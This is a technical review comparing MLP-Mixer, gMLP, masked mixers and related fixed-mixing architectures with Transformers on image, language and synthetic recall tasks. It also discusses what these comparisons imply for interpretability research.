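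A language model's loss per token also depends on its tokenizer, because longer tokens contain more text to predict. *Does the Mixer Matter?* corrects for this by reporting bits per character, which is the total loss divided by ln 2 and by the number of characters. The losses below don't need this correction because the models in each comparison use the same tokenizer.

### Mixer and the Vision Transformer

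Tolstikhin and colleagues gave each Mixer the same depth and width as the corresponding ViT, so each ViT has more parameters than its Mixer counterpart. For example, Mixer-B/16 has 59 million parameters, while *Pay Attention to MLPs* lists ViT-B/16 at 86 million.

The table shows accuracy on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, after training on datasets of three sizes. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet, and JFT-300M is a private Google dataset. The parameter count for ViT-H/14, 630 million, is calculated from its depth and width.

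| Training images | Mixer | ViT | ViT's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | B/16, 59M: 76.44% | B/16, 86M: 79.67% | 3.23 |
| ImageNet, 1.3 million | L/16, 207M: 71.76% | L/16, 307M: 76.11% | 4.35 |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | B/16, 59M: 80.64% | B/16, 86M: 84.59% | 3.95 |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | L/16, 207M: 82.89% | L/16, 307M: 84.46% | 1.57 |
| JFT-300M, 300 million | L/16, 207M: 84.82% | L/16, 307M: 85.63% | 0.81 |
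| JFT-300M, 300 million | H/14, 431M: 86.32% | H/14, about 630M: 86.65% | 0.33 |

The ViT was more accurate in every pair, but it also had almost 50 per cent more parameters. On the smaller datasets, extra parameters would not have made Mixer as accurate. Mixer-L/16 has more than twice as many parameters as ViT-B/16, yet it was less accurate by almost eight points after training on ImageNet alone and by 1.7 points after training on ImageNet-21k.

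With 300 million training images, the difference in parameters could explain nearly all of the gap. ViT-L/16 lies between Mixer-L/16 and Mixer-H/14 in size and accuracy. A straight line through the two Mixers' accuracies, with parameters on a logarithmic scale, gives 85.6 per cent at ViT-L/16's size of 307 million parameters, which matches ViT-L/16's accuracy. This is only a rough estimate from two models, and it probably favours Mixer because H/14 has smaller patches than L/16.

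Tolstikhin and colleagues were mainly interested in accuracy for a given amount of compute, and Mixer does better by that measure. Mixer-H/14 took about 1,010 core-days to train on Google's TPU chips, compared with 2,300 for ViT-H/14, and it classified more than twice as many images per second.

### Why more data helps Mixer

Mixer overfits on small datasets, meaning it fits its training images well but does worse on new ones. After training on ImageNet alone, Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 had nearly the same training loss, but ViT-B/16 was three points more accurate on new images. Larger networks overfitted more. The L/16 models were less accurate than the smaller B/16 models, by 4.7 points for Mixer and 3.6 for ViT.

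To isolate the effect of dataset size, Tolstikhin and colleagues trained models on 3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent of JFT-300M for the same number of steps. They froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs, using five labelled images per category. On the smallest subset, about nine million images, all the Mixers overfitted strongly. As the dataset grew, the large Mixers improved faster than the ResNets, and the gap between Mixer-L/16 and ViT-L/16 shrank.

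Mixer may need more data because its token-mixing weights are tied to positions. It has to learn a pattern separately in each part of an image, while a ViT can reuse what it learned in one part. A large dataset provides enough examples for this, and treating positions differently may then even help. Tolstikhin and colleagues speculate that attention favours functions that fit real images less well than the ones Mixer learns.

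The B/16 models do not fit this explanation, because ViT's lead grew from 3.2 points with ImageNet to 4.0 with ImageNet-21k. Perhaps a Mixer with 59 million parameters is too small to make full use of ImageNet-21k's 14 million images.

### ResMLP and gMLP against DeiT

In *Pay Attention to MLPs*, Liu and colleagues compared gMLP with Transformers at much closer sizes. Their main baseline was DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT but a better training recipe with stronger measures against overfitting. They found that gMLPs also overfit drastically without such measures, so they used a similar recipe. The table also includes the ResMLP-24 figure they took from the ResMLP paper. All these models were trained on ImageNet alone at a resolution of 224.

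| Size | DeiT | gMLP | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5M: 72.2% | 6M: 72.3% | – |
| Small | 22M: 79.8% | 20M: 79.6% | 30M: 79.4% |
| Base | 86M: 81.8% | 73M: 81.6% | – |

Repeated runs differ by about 0.1 points, so gMLP and DeiT are practically equal at all three sizes. ResMLP, which lacks gMLP's gate, needs more parameters for similar accuracy. A version with 45 million parameters reached 79.7 per cent, slightly less than DeiT-S with half as many.

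The training recipe can matter as much as the architecture. DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 are the same network, with 86 million parameters. The network's accuracy was 77.9 per cent in the original ViT results (at a higher resolution), 79.67 per cent in Tolstikhin and colleagues' comparison, and 81.8 per cent with DeiT's recipe. That range is wider than the gap between Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16. However, Mixer-B/16 improved little when Liu and colleagues retrained it in their own setup. Its accuracy rose from 76.4 to 77.3 per cent, still below that of gMLP-S, which has a third as many parameters.

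Neither attention models nor their attention-free replacements used parameters especially efficiently by the standards of the time. The convolutional network EfficientNet-B3 reached 81.6 per cent with 12 million parameters, the same accuracy as gMLP-B with 73 million. However, EfficientNet-B3 used images of 300 by 300 pixels. These results date from 2021 or earlier, so they are evidence about the architectures, not about today's best image models.

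### Filling in missing words

Tolstikhin and colleagues left open whether Mixer would work for language. Liu and colleagues tested this by training several architectures with almost exactly the same number of parameters to fill in missing words, as BERT does. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens.

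BERT with 110 million parameters reached a perplexity of 4.37, or 4.26 with a better way of representing positions. Mixer with 112 million parameters had a worse perplexity of 5.34. Even a Transformer with 67 million parameters did better, at 4.91.

gMLP performed much better than Mixer, with a perplexity of 4.35 at 102 million parameters. Most of the improvement came from the gate, since a version with a purely linear mixing step had a perplexity of 5.14 at 92 million parameters. As the models grew, gMLP caught up with the Transformer and then slightly overtook it, reaching 3.43 with 357 million parameters against 3.47 with 365 million.

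These text models have very few token-mixing weights. Liu and colleagues noticed that gMLPs learned nearly the same weight for all pairs of tokens at the same offset, so they built this pattern into the architecture and found no loss of quality. For 128 tokens, the change reduces a mixing matrix from 16,384 separate weights to 255.

Models with the same perplexity can be good at different tasks. Liu and colleagues trained larger versions of their models further on specific tasks. In MNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD v2, it finds the answer to a question in a passage or recognises that the passage contains no answer. The MNLI scores are accuracies, and the SQuAD scores measure overlap with the correct answer.

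| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | MNLI | SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110M | 4.17 | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| gMLP-base | 130M | 4.28 | 83.7 | 70.1 |
| aMLP-base | 109M | 3.95 | 85.9 | 80.9 |
| BERT-large | 336M | 3.35 | 87.0 | 81.0 |
| gMLP-large | 365M | 3.32 | 86.2 | 78.3 |
| aMLP-large | 316M | 3.19 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| gMLP-xlarge | 941M | 2.89 | 87.7 | 82.1 |

gMLP-large has slightly more parameters and a slightly lower perplexity than BERT-large, but it scored 2.7 points lower on SQuAD v2. A gMLP did overtake BERT-large on this task, but it had nearly three times as many parameters. On a sentiment task that involves only one sentence at a time, gMLP was slightly better than BERT at both sizes. Liu and colleagues suspected that gMLP's weakness lay in relating two pieces of text to each other.

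To test this, Liu and colleagues added a small attention module to gMLP's gate and called the result aMLP. The module has a single head of size 64 or 128, while BERT's attention layers have 12 or 16 heads with a total size of 768 or 1,024. aMLP beat BERT on both tasks with slightly fewer parameters, and the large version led by 4.4 points on SQuAD v2. In the examples they plotted, the small heads mainly connected matching parts of the two sentences.

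Fixed mixing can apparently replace most of what attention does in BERT, but a small amount of attention still helps a lot. Keeping that small amount may suit interpretability better than removing attention completely. aMLP-base has 36 heads, one in each block, while BERT-base has 144, so a researcher would have fewer attention patterns to explain, and most of them would probably serve the same kind of function.

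### Small text classifiers without pre-training

Mai and colleagues compared HyperMixer with other architectures in much smaller models. They gave every model the same channel-mixing MLPs and adjusted the token-mixing part so that each had 11 million parameters. FNet had only 9.5 million because it has no trained mixing weights. They trained the models on each task without pre-training. The table shows accuracy on held-out data, averaged over ten runs. SNLI is similar to MNLI. QQP is about whether two questions mean the same thing, QNLI about whether a sentence answers a question, and SST about the sentiment of a sentence.

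| Task | Transformer | MLP-Mixer | gMLP | FNet | HyperMixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 65.4 | 63.9 | 60.8 | 59.7 | 66.2 |
| SNLI | 80.9 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 75.3 | 81.9 |
| QQP | 82.8 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 79.4 | 85.6 |
| QNLI | 67.3 | 68.1 | 60.5 | 59.9 | 78.0 |
| SST | 79.0 | 80.1 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 80.7 |

HyperMixer, whose mixing depends on the input, was the most accurate MLP-based model on every task and was also ahead of the Transformer. Mixer and the Transformer were within 1.5 points of each other on every task, and neither was consistently better. The QNLI result is especially uncertain, because both models' accuracy varied by about two points between runs and the Transformer was ahead on the separate test set. Mixer's accuracy looks surprisingly good given its poor perplexity in the BERT experiments, but the training was very different. The Transformer's 65 per cent on MNLI is about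 20 points below that of BERT-base after pre-training. Perhaps attention has an advantage in language only when there is much more training text, which would be the opposite of the pattern on images.

Mai and colleagues say that their findings may not hold for larger, pre-trained models. They also changed gMLP to fit their framework, using its block for token mixing and keeping a separate MLP for channel mixing. The modified version's low scores on MNLI and QNLI therefore don't contradict the results of Liu and colleagues.

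### Predicting the next token

Badger compared masked mixers with Transformers built like Meta's Llama models, giving both the same training time on the same hardware. The masked mixers were usually 1,024 channels wide and the Transformers 512, because at those widths a mixer and a Transformer with the same number of layers need about the same memory during training. Badger also tried a wider Transformer and a narrower mixer, but both trained less efficiently.

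The first dataset was TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories with simple vocabulary. After 12 hours of training on a consumer graphics card, the best mixer had a loss of 1.82 on held-out stories, and a Transformer with Llama's default of 32 attention heads had a loss of 1.91. Reducing the number of heads to four lowered the Transformer's loss to 1.71, below the mixer's. On four older V100 data-centre cards, which could not run a fast implementation of attention called Flash Attention 2, the two models were nearly equal, with losses of 1.73 for the tuned Transformer and 1.72 for the mixer.

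Badger then trained 16-layer models for about 20 hours on FineWeb-edu, a more varied dataset of educational web pages with 10 billion tokens. With contexts of 32 or 128 tokens, the masked mixer reached a lower loss than the Transformer. With 512 tokens or more, the Transformer's loss was lower, by about 2 per cent at 512. In the blog post *Masked Mixers II*, Badger notes that this gap narrowed during training and extrapolates that the mixer would reach the lower loss with more compute.

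According to Badger, context length has this effect because predicting one token from many requires a model to ignore most of its input, which attention does well. With only a few earlier tokens, there is less to ignore. There is less support for the alternative explanation that attention filters out the randomness of natural language. When Badger let both models use the text on either side of the missing token, which should make the token easier to determine, the gap between them stayed almost the same.

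### Badger's models at equal size

The widths allow an estimate of how many parameters the FineWeb-edu models have. If both have MLPs four times as wide as the model itself, and separate matrices for input and output tokens, the counts for a context of 512 and a vocabulary of 8,000 are

$$\text{masked mixer: } 16\,(2 \cdot 1024 \cdot 4096 + 512^2) + 2 \cdot 8000 \cdot 1024 \approx 155 \text{ million},$$

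$$\text{Transformer: } 16\,(4 \cdot 512^2 + 3 \cdot 512 \cdot 2048) + 2 \cdot 8000 \cdot 512 \approx 75 \text{ million}.$$

(Llama's MLPs have three weight matrices instead of two, hence the factor of 3. The mask sets nearly half of the mixer's token-mixing weights to zero, but this changes its total by only about 1 per cent.)

The masked mixer therefore has about twice as many parameters as the Transformer. It had lower loss at short contexts when the two models were given equal time and memory, but whether it would at equal parameters is unknown. At 512 tokens, the Transformer had lower loss with half the parameters. Matching by memory helps find the best model a given machine can train, but it leaves an interpretability researcher with about twice as many weights to explain in the mixer.

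Badger's experiments with FineMath, a dataset of mathematical web pages, include a pair of models with more similar parameter counts. The counts in the table come from the same formulas. The last column shows accuracy on a retrieval task after further training on 180,000 pairs of texts and short summaries. In this task, the model picks which of 32 texts matches a given summary.

| Model | Parameters (estimate) | Next-token loss | Retrieval accuracy |
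|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 16 layers, width 512 | 75M | 1.39 | 66.2% |
| Masked mixer, 16 layers, width 512 | 46M | 1.79 | 81.2% |
| Masked mixer, 32 layers, width 512 | 84M | 1.65 | 84.6% |
| Masked mixer, 16 layers, width 1,024 | 155M | 1.53 | 86.0% |

The 32-layer mixer has slightly more parameters than the Transformer and was trained with about the same compute, yet its loss was much higher, with a perplexity of 5.2 compared with 4.0. This gap probably overstates the mixer's disadvantage, because Badger padded the beginning of short texts with meaningless tokens, which the Transformer could mask out and the mixer could not.

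On retrieval, even the smallest mixer was 15 points more accurate than the Transformer, despite having fewer parameters and a higher loss. Badger argues that a model can discard information and still predict one token well, but that doing so harms its representation of a whole text. With more training pairs, the widest mixer scored 98.2 per cent, against 95.1 per cent for e5 Mistral Instruct, a retrieval model with about 7 billion parameters. That comparison favours the mixer, which had trained on the same kind of data. On summaries of FineWeb-edu texts, e5 Mistral Instruct was almost perfect and a masked mixer reached 92.8 per cent.

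*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly finds that, for a given amount of training compute, masked mixers are usually better at encoding text and Transformers are usually better at generating it. When the two were combined, the Transformer decoder trained less efficiently with embeddings from a frozen mixer encoder than without them.

### Recurrent and hybrid models

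Masked mixers have a higher loss at long contexts, and they are also inefficient at generating text. A Transformer can store its keys and values for earlier tokens, while a masked mixer has to process the whole context again for each new token. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (Badger, 2026) addresses this by restricting the mixing matrix so that all entries in a row, or all entries in a column, have the same value except for a decay with distance. The model can then replace the matrix with a running sum when it generates text, which makes it recurrent, but its mixing weights are still the same for every input.

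At equal training speed and memory, the recurrent mixer trained slightly less efficiently than the Transformer and the original masked mixer, but more efficiently than Mamba 2. The models again differed greatly in size, with widths of 1,024 for the recurrent mixer, 512 for the Transformer and 256 for Mamba 2. Per parameter, Mamba 2 was only slightly less efficient than the Transformer, and it fell behind because it ran more slowly on the hardware. Badger acknowledges that masked mixers have "lower training efficiency on a per-parameter basis" than Transformers. At equal size, recurrence with input-dependent weights therefore seems to reduce training efficiency only slightly, while fixed mixing reduces it more.

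These small models differed most on tasks that involve finding information in a text. On a version of SQuAD in which the model completes a sentence with an answer from the passage, the Transformer scored 23.0, Mamba 2 scored 10.2 and the recurrent mixer scored 1.5. On SWDE, which involves extracting facts from web pages, they scored 21.1, 2.3 and 3.5 respectively. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with no passage to search, the recurrent mixer scored 50.0 per cent, about the same as the Transformer's 48.1 per cent, while Mamba 2 scored 34.0 per cent. The recurrent mixer also scored higher than the Transformer on SQuAD v2, so the pattern is not completely consistent.

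Several recent language models combine attention with recurrent layers. Badger lists Granite 4 and Nemotron 3, which use Mamba layers, and Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, which use gated delta networks, another kind of recurrent layer. The recurrent layers in these models are input-dependent. Fixed mixing is used mostly in smaller and more specialised work, such as the retrieval models above and the image classifiers for small devices in *VeloxNet*.

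## Which tasks need token mixing that depends on the input?

Predicting natural text takes many skills at once, so researchers cannot tell from a difference in loss which skill the weaker model lacks. They also compare architectures on artificial tasks, where they know which tokens determine each answer. In some of these tasks the relevant tokens are always at the same positions, so fixed mixing can collect them. In others the positions depend on the content of the sequence, so the model has to find the relevant tokens in each new sequence.

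### Parity of a few fixed bits

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied small Transformers from the Pythia family, with 14 to 410 million parameters, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. The ability to repeat a string appeared abruptly during training, at a different time for each random starting point, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. They then took the checkpoint just before such a jump and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from just after the jump. This recovered most of the improvement, so the slow part was apparently learning which tokens to attend to.

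To study this in isolation, they designed a task with a known correct attention pattern. Each sequence consists of 16 random input bits and 16 output bits, and each output bit is the parity of three of the input bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1, otherwise 0). In matrix form,

$$y = Ax \bmod 2,$$

where $A$ is a 16 by 16 table of zeros and ones with exactly $s = 3$ ones in every row. Suppose the first row selects bits 2, 5 and 11. If those bits are 1, 1 and 0, the first output bit is 0. Baherwani and colleagues drew $A$ at random once per training run and then kept it, so the first output bit always depends on positions 2, 5 and 11, whatever the bits are.

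They trained a one-layer Transformer with 128 channels and eight heads. Its loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and each drop corresponded to learning one row of $A$. When they added $A$ to the attention scores by hand, the model learned the task almost immediately. The difficulty is therefore in finding the right bits rather than computing their parity. The hardest tables had 1s in about half of each row, perhaps because there are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16 but only 560 ways to choose three. With 32 input bits, the Transformer learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all 32.

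MLP-Mixer learned the 16-bit task about ten times faster than the Transformer. Baherwani and colleagues also tried Mamba, RWKV, Gated DeltaNet, xLSTM and a linear recurrent network, but none of these made progress with 16 bits and three ones per row of $A$. With 32 bits, only the Mixer made progress. A likely reason is that a Mixer has a separate weight for each pair of positions, so training can write $A$ into the weights more or less directly. A Transformer has to produce the same pattern through queries and keys, whose weights are shared by all positions and whose values also vary with the random bits.

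Baherwani and colleagues do not report the Mixer's parameter count, so we can't tell whether the two models were the same size. The Transformer layer has 65,536 attention weights and 131,072 MLP weights, while a mixing matrix for 32 tokens has only 1,024 weights. If the Mixer had the same width and channel-mixing MLP as the Transformer, it would have been smaller, and extra parameters would not explain its lead. They could explain it if the Mixer was wider or deeper.

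It is also unclear which Mixer they used, because they describe its token mixing as "a static learned matrix" in one place and as an MLP in two others. The learned weights of a single matrix could be compared with $A$ entry by entry, but an MLP's hidden units might already combine the bits, which would make $A$ harder to recover. They plotted the Transformer's attention patterns next to $A$ but reported only the loss for the Mixer, so whether the Mixer's weights are readable remains open even on this very simple task.

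### Cellular automata

In the second task, a row of coloured cells changes step by step. A lookup table gives each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. The model reads one row after another and predicts the next cell. Some versions use a single table throughout. Others draw one of many tables for each sequence, so the model has to work out from the earlier rows which table applies. One set of runs used 256 tables, four colours and 16 rows.

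On this task, a four-layer Transformer did better than the Mixer and every other architecture tested. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the Mixer has to learn the three-cell window separately at each position, whereas attention can express "look at the three cells above" once for all positions. If they are right, a Mixer that uses the same weight for every pair of positions the same distance apart, as the text version of gMLP does, should do much better, but they did not try this.

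On the versions with many tables, the Mixer may have struggled with searching for earlier examples as well as with the window. To predict the cell below a red-blue-red neighbourhood, it helps to find an earlier red-blue-red and see what came next, and the location of that earlier match depends on the colours. Running the Mixer with a single table, where there is nothing to search for, would help separate the two explanations.

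Baherwani and colleagues regard both tasks as positional and caution that context-dependent patterns such as induction may behave differently. Their results therefore support only the conclusion that a Mixer can learn an arbitrary fixed pattern faster than a Transformer, but gains nothing from the pattern being the same everywhere.

### Learning from examples in the input

The right answer can depend on the whole input even if the model doesn't need to select particular tokens. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) studies in-context learning, in which a model infers a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In the paper's regression task, each token except the last contains a point $x_i$ with eight coordinates and a number $y_i = x_i \cdot \beta + \text{noise}$. The hidden vector $\beta$ is new in every sequence.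 The last token contains only a point $x_q$, and the model has to predict its number.

The best possible prediction is a formula known as ridge regression,

$$\hat y_q = x_q^{\top}\Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top} + n\sigma^2 I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i x_i y_i,$$

where $n = 8$ is the number of coordinates and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Both sums treat all the examples alike. A network could compute the products within each token by channel mixing and then add them up across positions with fixed, equal weights. The content of an example affects what it contributes to the sum, but not how strongly the model should read from its position.

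Tong and Pehlevan compared Transformers, Mixers and plain MLPs, which receive the whole input as one long vector, at equal training compute. All three came close to the lowest possible error with enough compute, though Transformers were slightly ahead when there was less. Plain MLPs learned nothing useful from contexts of more than 26 examples, but the Mixer stayed near the lowest possible error even for very long contexts, and did so more consistently than the Transformer.

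The classification task is closer to a search. The points belong to 2,048 clusters, each with one of 32 labels. A sequence shows eight labelled points from two clusters, then an unlabelled point from one of the two. A model can answer by finding the examples that resemble the unlabelled point and copying their label. All three architectures reached almost zero loss with enough compute, and plain MLPs needed slightly less than the others. The Mixer's loss rose a little with longer contexts, but not when the points had more coordinates. To check that the models weren't just recalling labels from training, Tong and Pehlevan tested them on new clusters and on clusters with swapped labels. All three passed when the training data had enough variety.

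A network with fixed mixing can apparently compare tokens and copy the matching answer. The rigid format probably makes this feasible. The query is always last and the examples are always in the same places, so the network can learn a separate comparison for each of the eight examples.

Language is less accommodating. A text contains many queries, at positions that no one knows in advance, and its tokens come from a vocabulary of many thousands instead of a space in which similar items lie close together. Tong and Pehlevan also trained on an endless supply of new sequences. They expect Transformers to do better when data is limited, and in the regression task Transformers already needed less variety in the training data before they stopped memorising and started learning from the context. Both architectures were simplified, too. The Mixer had one matrix per mixing step and no residual connections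 or normalisation, and the Transformer had a single head per layer. (On three further tasks, such as finding the odd one out among six points, plain MLPs beat Transformers, but Tong and Pehlevan didn't test Mixers on these.)

Mai and colleagues measured how much training data a Mixer needs to learn a search task. Their sequences contain pairs of matching shapes with different heights, and the model has to replace each height with the pair's average, so it has to find each shape's partner. The Mixer solved the task, but it needed five to ten times as many training examples as attention or HyperMixer to reach the same error. They attribute this to the Mixer's position-specific weights. They also used gradients to measure how strongly each output depended on each input. The links between matching shapes were clearly visible in the attention model and HyperMixer, and weaker in the Mixer.

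### Freezing parts of a Transformer

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, approached the question from the other direction. They started with a Transformer and fixed parts of it at their random initial values. The Frozen-QK model never trains the matrices that produce queries and keys. Its attention patterns still depend on the input, because the tokens' vectors do. The Frozen-MLP model never trains its MLPs. MixiT, short for Mixing Transformer, replaces the attention pattern with a random matrix that stays the same for every input and throughout training. In the notation used for attention above, one head computes

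$$(I + M - \bar M)\,X\,W_V,$$

where $M$ is the random matrix and $\bar M$ contains the average of each of its rows, so that every position's weights sum to one. MixiT trains only the embeddings, the value matrices and the MLPs.

The table shows accuracy on the tasks that MixiT handled well. In the parentheses task, the model decides whether a string of 40 brackets is balanced. The memorisation task uses random key-value pairs. In the Yelp task, the model classifies restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative.

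| Task | Transformer | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Memorisation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

None of these tasks requires a search. In a sum of two ten-digit numbers, digits with the same place value are always the same distance apart. Dong and colleagues suggest that the sentiment of a review depends mostly on its words taken together. A random mixture of positions works if the later layers can undo it, and several different mixtures work better than one. One version of MixiT got 35 per cent of the ten-digit sums right with 16 heads per layer, each with its own random matrix, and 92 per cent with 256 heads.

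The memorisation result changes when the network is too small to store everything easily. Dong and colleagues gave a two-layer model 262,144 random pairs to learn. The ordinary Transformer learned all of them, storing 2.98 bits per trained parameter. Frozen-QK learned 69 per cent (2.25 bits per trained parameter), MixiT 67 per cent (2.18) and Frozen-MLP 19 per cent (1.13). The MLPs store most of the information, but trained attention adds more capacity than expected from its share of the parameters.

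MixiT failed at retrieval, a task in which the model reads a list of random key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and has to produce its value. Its accuracy dropped sharply once the lists contained up to 20 pairs. Frozen-QK handled lists of that size but began to fail at 40. The ordinary Transformer and even Frozen-MLP solved the task at every length tested.

Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to the absence of induction heads, the second-layer heads of the induction circuit. These heads need attention patterns that change with the input, and MixiT's patterns are fixed. Frozen-QK did form the two-layer circuit, although training never changed its query and key matrices. The rest of the network learned to produce vectors for which those random matrices picked out the right tokens. For these list lengths, the model needed patterns that depend on the input, but not trained query and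 key weights. The query and key matrices of this circuit contain nothing learned, which is a reason for caution when trying to understand a model from its weights alone.

In language modelling on FineWeb-edu, Frozen-QK had a perplexity of about 24, close to the Transformer's 21, while MixiT had about 59. Dong and colleagues conclude that language modelling requires input-dependent patterns. But MixiT's mixing weights are random as well as fixed, and a model that learns weights and then uses the same ones for every input can do far better. Badger's masked mixers, for example, came close to a Transformer's loss on the same dataset, though with more parameters. So much of MixiT's disadvantage may come from its weights being random rather than fixed.

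### Recall in language models

Retrieval also matters in ordinary text. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models and looked for the tokens that attention-free models predicted less well than attention models. They singled out tokens that complete a rare pair seen earlier in the same text. For example, if "Tim Rice" appears in a passage and "Tim" appears again later, a model can recall "Rice" from the context. These recall tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text but accounted for 82 per cent of the average gap between attention and attention-free models.

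The table shows the perplexity of some of their smaller models, which have roughly similar parameter counts. The long-convolution model has fixed mixing and no gates. In each channel, it learns one weight for each distance between positions. Hyena adds gates similar to gMLP's. Arora and colleagues show that the version of RWKV they tested is also a gated convolution with fixed filters.

| Model | Parameters | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
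|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125M | 2.2 | 12.5 |
| Long convolution | 128M | 25.6 | 16.5 |
| Hyena | 158M | 5.0 | 12.3 |
| RWKV | 169M | 5.7 | 12.3 |

Fixed token mixing with gates matches attention on ordinary tokens but is clearly worse on recall. Without gates, it is worse than attention on both and very poor on recall. Recall improves only slowly as parameters are added. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, while a Hyena model with 1.4 billion had 3.43.

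These results were surprising because gated convolutions had solved earlier artificial recall tasks perfectly. Those tasks had a tiny vocabulary and a single query at a fixed position, roughly the format in which Mixers did well in Tong and Pehlevan's experiments. Arora and colleagues therefore defined multi-query associative recall, in which the model must answer many queries at varying distances from their keys. For example, after "A 4 B 3 C 6", it should follow A with 4 and C with 6 wherever those letters reappear. Two-layer attention models with 64 channels solved this task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. Gated convolutions reached 90 per cent accuracy only with at least as many channels as the sequence had tokens.

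The difference arises because the distance between a query and its key varies. A fixed filter can retrieve information from 10 tokens back, but the next query may need information from 9 back. Arora and colleagues found that the trained convolutions seemed to support only some of the possible distances. They prove that fixed filters can solve the task in principle, but the number of parameters in their construction grows with the length of the sequence, whereas with attention it depends only on the vocabulary. Arora and colleagues did not test Mixers, but a Mixer probably has the same problem. Its weights can differ between positions, unlike a convolution's, but they still don't change with the input.

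Adding attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution with about 360 million parameters tested whether recall was what the model lacked. The attention was applied only at tokens that had already appeared in the text. It closed 85 per cent of the gap on recall tokens and brought overall perplexity to 9.54, compared with 9.44 for the full attention model. The same amount of attention at randomly chosen tokens did not improve recall, so the gain depended on applying attention at the tokens that needed it.

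### Input-dependent mixing is not always enough

Recurrent models with input-dependent mixing vary a lot in how well they recall. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tested three models with 570,000 to 660,000 parameters on recalling items from a list of 16 pairs. The Transformer reached 100 per cent accuracy and Mamba reached 97.8 per cent. An LSTM, an older recurrent network that also computes its gates from the input, scored 0.5 per cent, which is chance.

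One limit on recurrent models is the size of their memory. In the simplest form of linear attention, the hidden state is a matrix $H$. The model stores a pair by adding the product of its key and value vectors, and looks it up by multiplying with a query:

$$H_t = H_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = H_t^{\top} q_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t^{\top} k_i)\,v_i.$$

If the keys are perpendicular unit vectors and the query equals one of them, the result is exactly the matching value. When there are more keys than dimensions, the keys overlap and the result also includes parts of other values, the same kind of interference as in superposition. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) found that, for a vocabulary of 8,192, the number of pairs a model can recall is roughly the number of entries in $H$ divided by 32. Changing the number of parameters with the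 size of $H$ fixed made little difference.

By this measure, today's linear-attention models have ample memory capacity. Lindqvist and Orvieto took a single layer with the state size of a 340-million-parameter language model and trained it specifically to recall pairs, and it learned 3,442 of 4,096. But when they trained whole models of that size on ordinary text, four linear-attention designs had losses 0.12 to 0.22 higher than softmax attention on recall tokens, and almost the same loss elsewhere. They suspected that ordinary text contains too few examples of recall, since only 1.7 per cent of its tokens met their definition. In the last fifth of training, they repeated sentences within the context and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from a long context. Together, these changes eliminated the gap with a normally trained Transformer in long-distance recall, but made general language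 modelling slightly worse.

For these recurrent models, poor recall is therefore partly a result of training. There is no comparable evidence that training contributes to poor recall in models with fixed mixing. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) cites earlier findings that purely linear state-space models, whose recurrent updates are the same for every input, cannot do associative recall at all. According to the paper, designers added multiplication between tokens so that the models could compare tokens.

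### Consequences for interpretability

A model that cannot perform a behaviour has no circuit for it, so before looking for induction in a Mixer, a researcher would have to check that the model continues repeated sequences at the relevant length. A good average loss doesn't establish this, because tokens that require recall are so rare that a model can predict them badly and still predict most text well.

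If a fixed-mixing model performs recall, the mechanism may well be larger and harder to describe than a Transformer's. Two attention heads in successive layers can handle a repetition at any distance. A fixed-mixing network needs different weights for different distances, and the widths Arora and colleagues needed suggest that this takes more components as the text gets longer.

Tasks without a search are better candidates for fixed mixing, but the choice of model still matters. MixiT can add ten-digit numbers, but its token mixing isn't learned, so the explanation can only come from its embeddings, value matrices and MLPs. A Mixer trained on the parity task would be more promising, because the correct pattern is known and could be compared with the weights. For recall, the convolutional model with three partial attention layers may be the easiest to study, because a researcher would know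 in advance which layers and tokens to examine for the circuit.

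## Are fixed mixing weights easier to read than attention patterns?

Each hidden unit in a trained Mixer's token-mixing MLPs has one incoming weight per patch, so with 196 patches its weights can be drawn as a 14 by 14 map showing how strongly each patch feeds into the unit. Mixer-B/16 has 12 layers with 384 of these units each, so 4,608 maps cover all of them, and these maps stay the same for every image. An attention head has no such fixed map because its pattern changes with the input.

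### The first layers of Mixer-B/16

Tolstikhin and colleagues plotted the weights of units from the first three token-mixing MLPs of a Mixer-B/16 trained on 300 million images. Some units read from the whole image and others from smaller regions. Many came in pairs with opposite phase, meaning one unit has positive weights where the other has negative ones. They saw no clear structure in deeper layers. They note that the structure depends on the training settings, so another Mixer might have quite different weight patterns.

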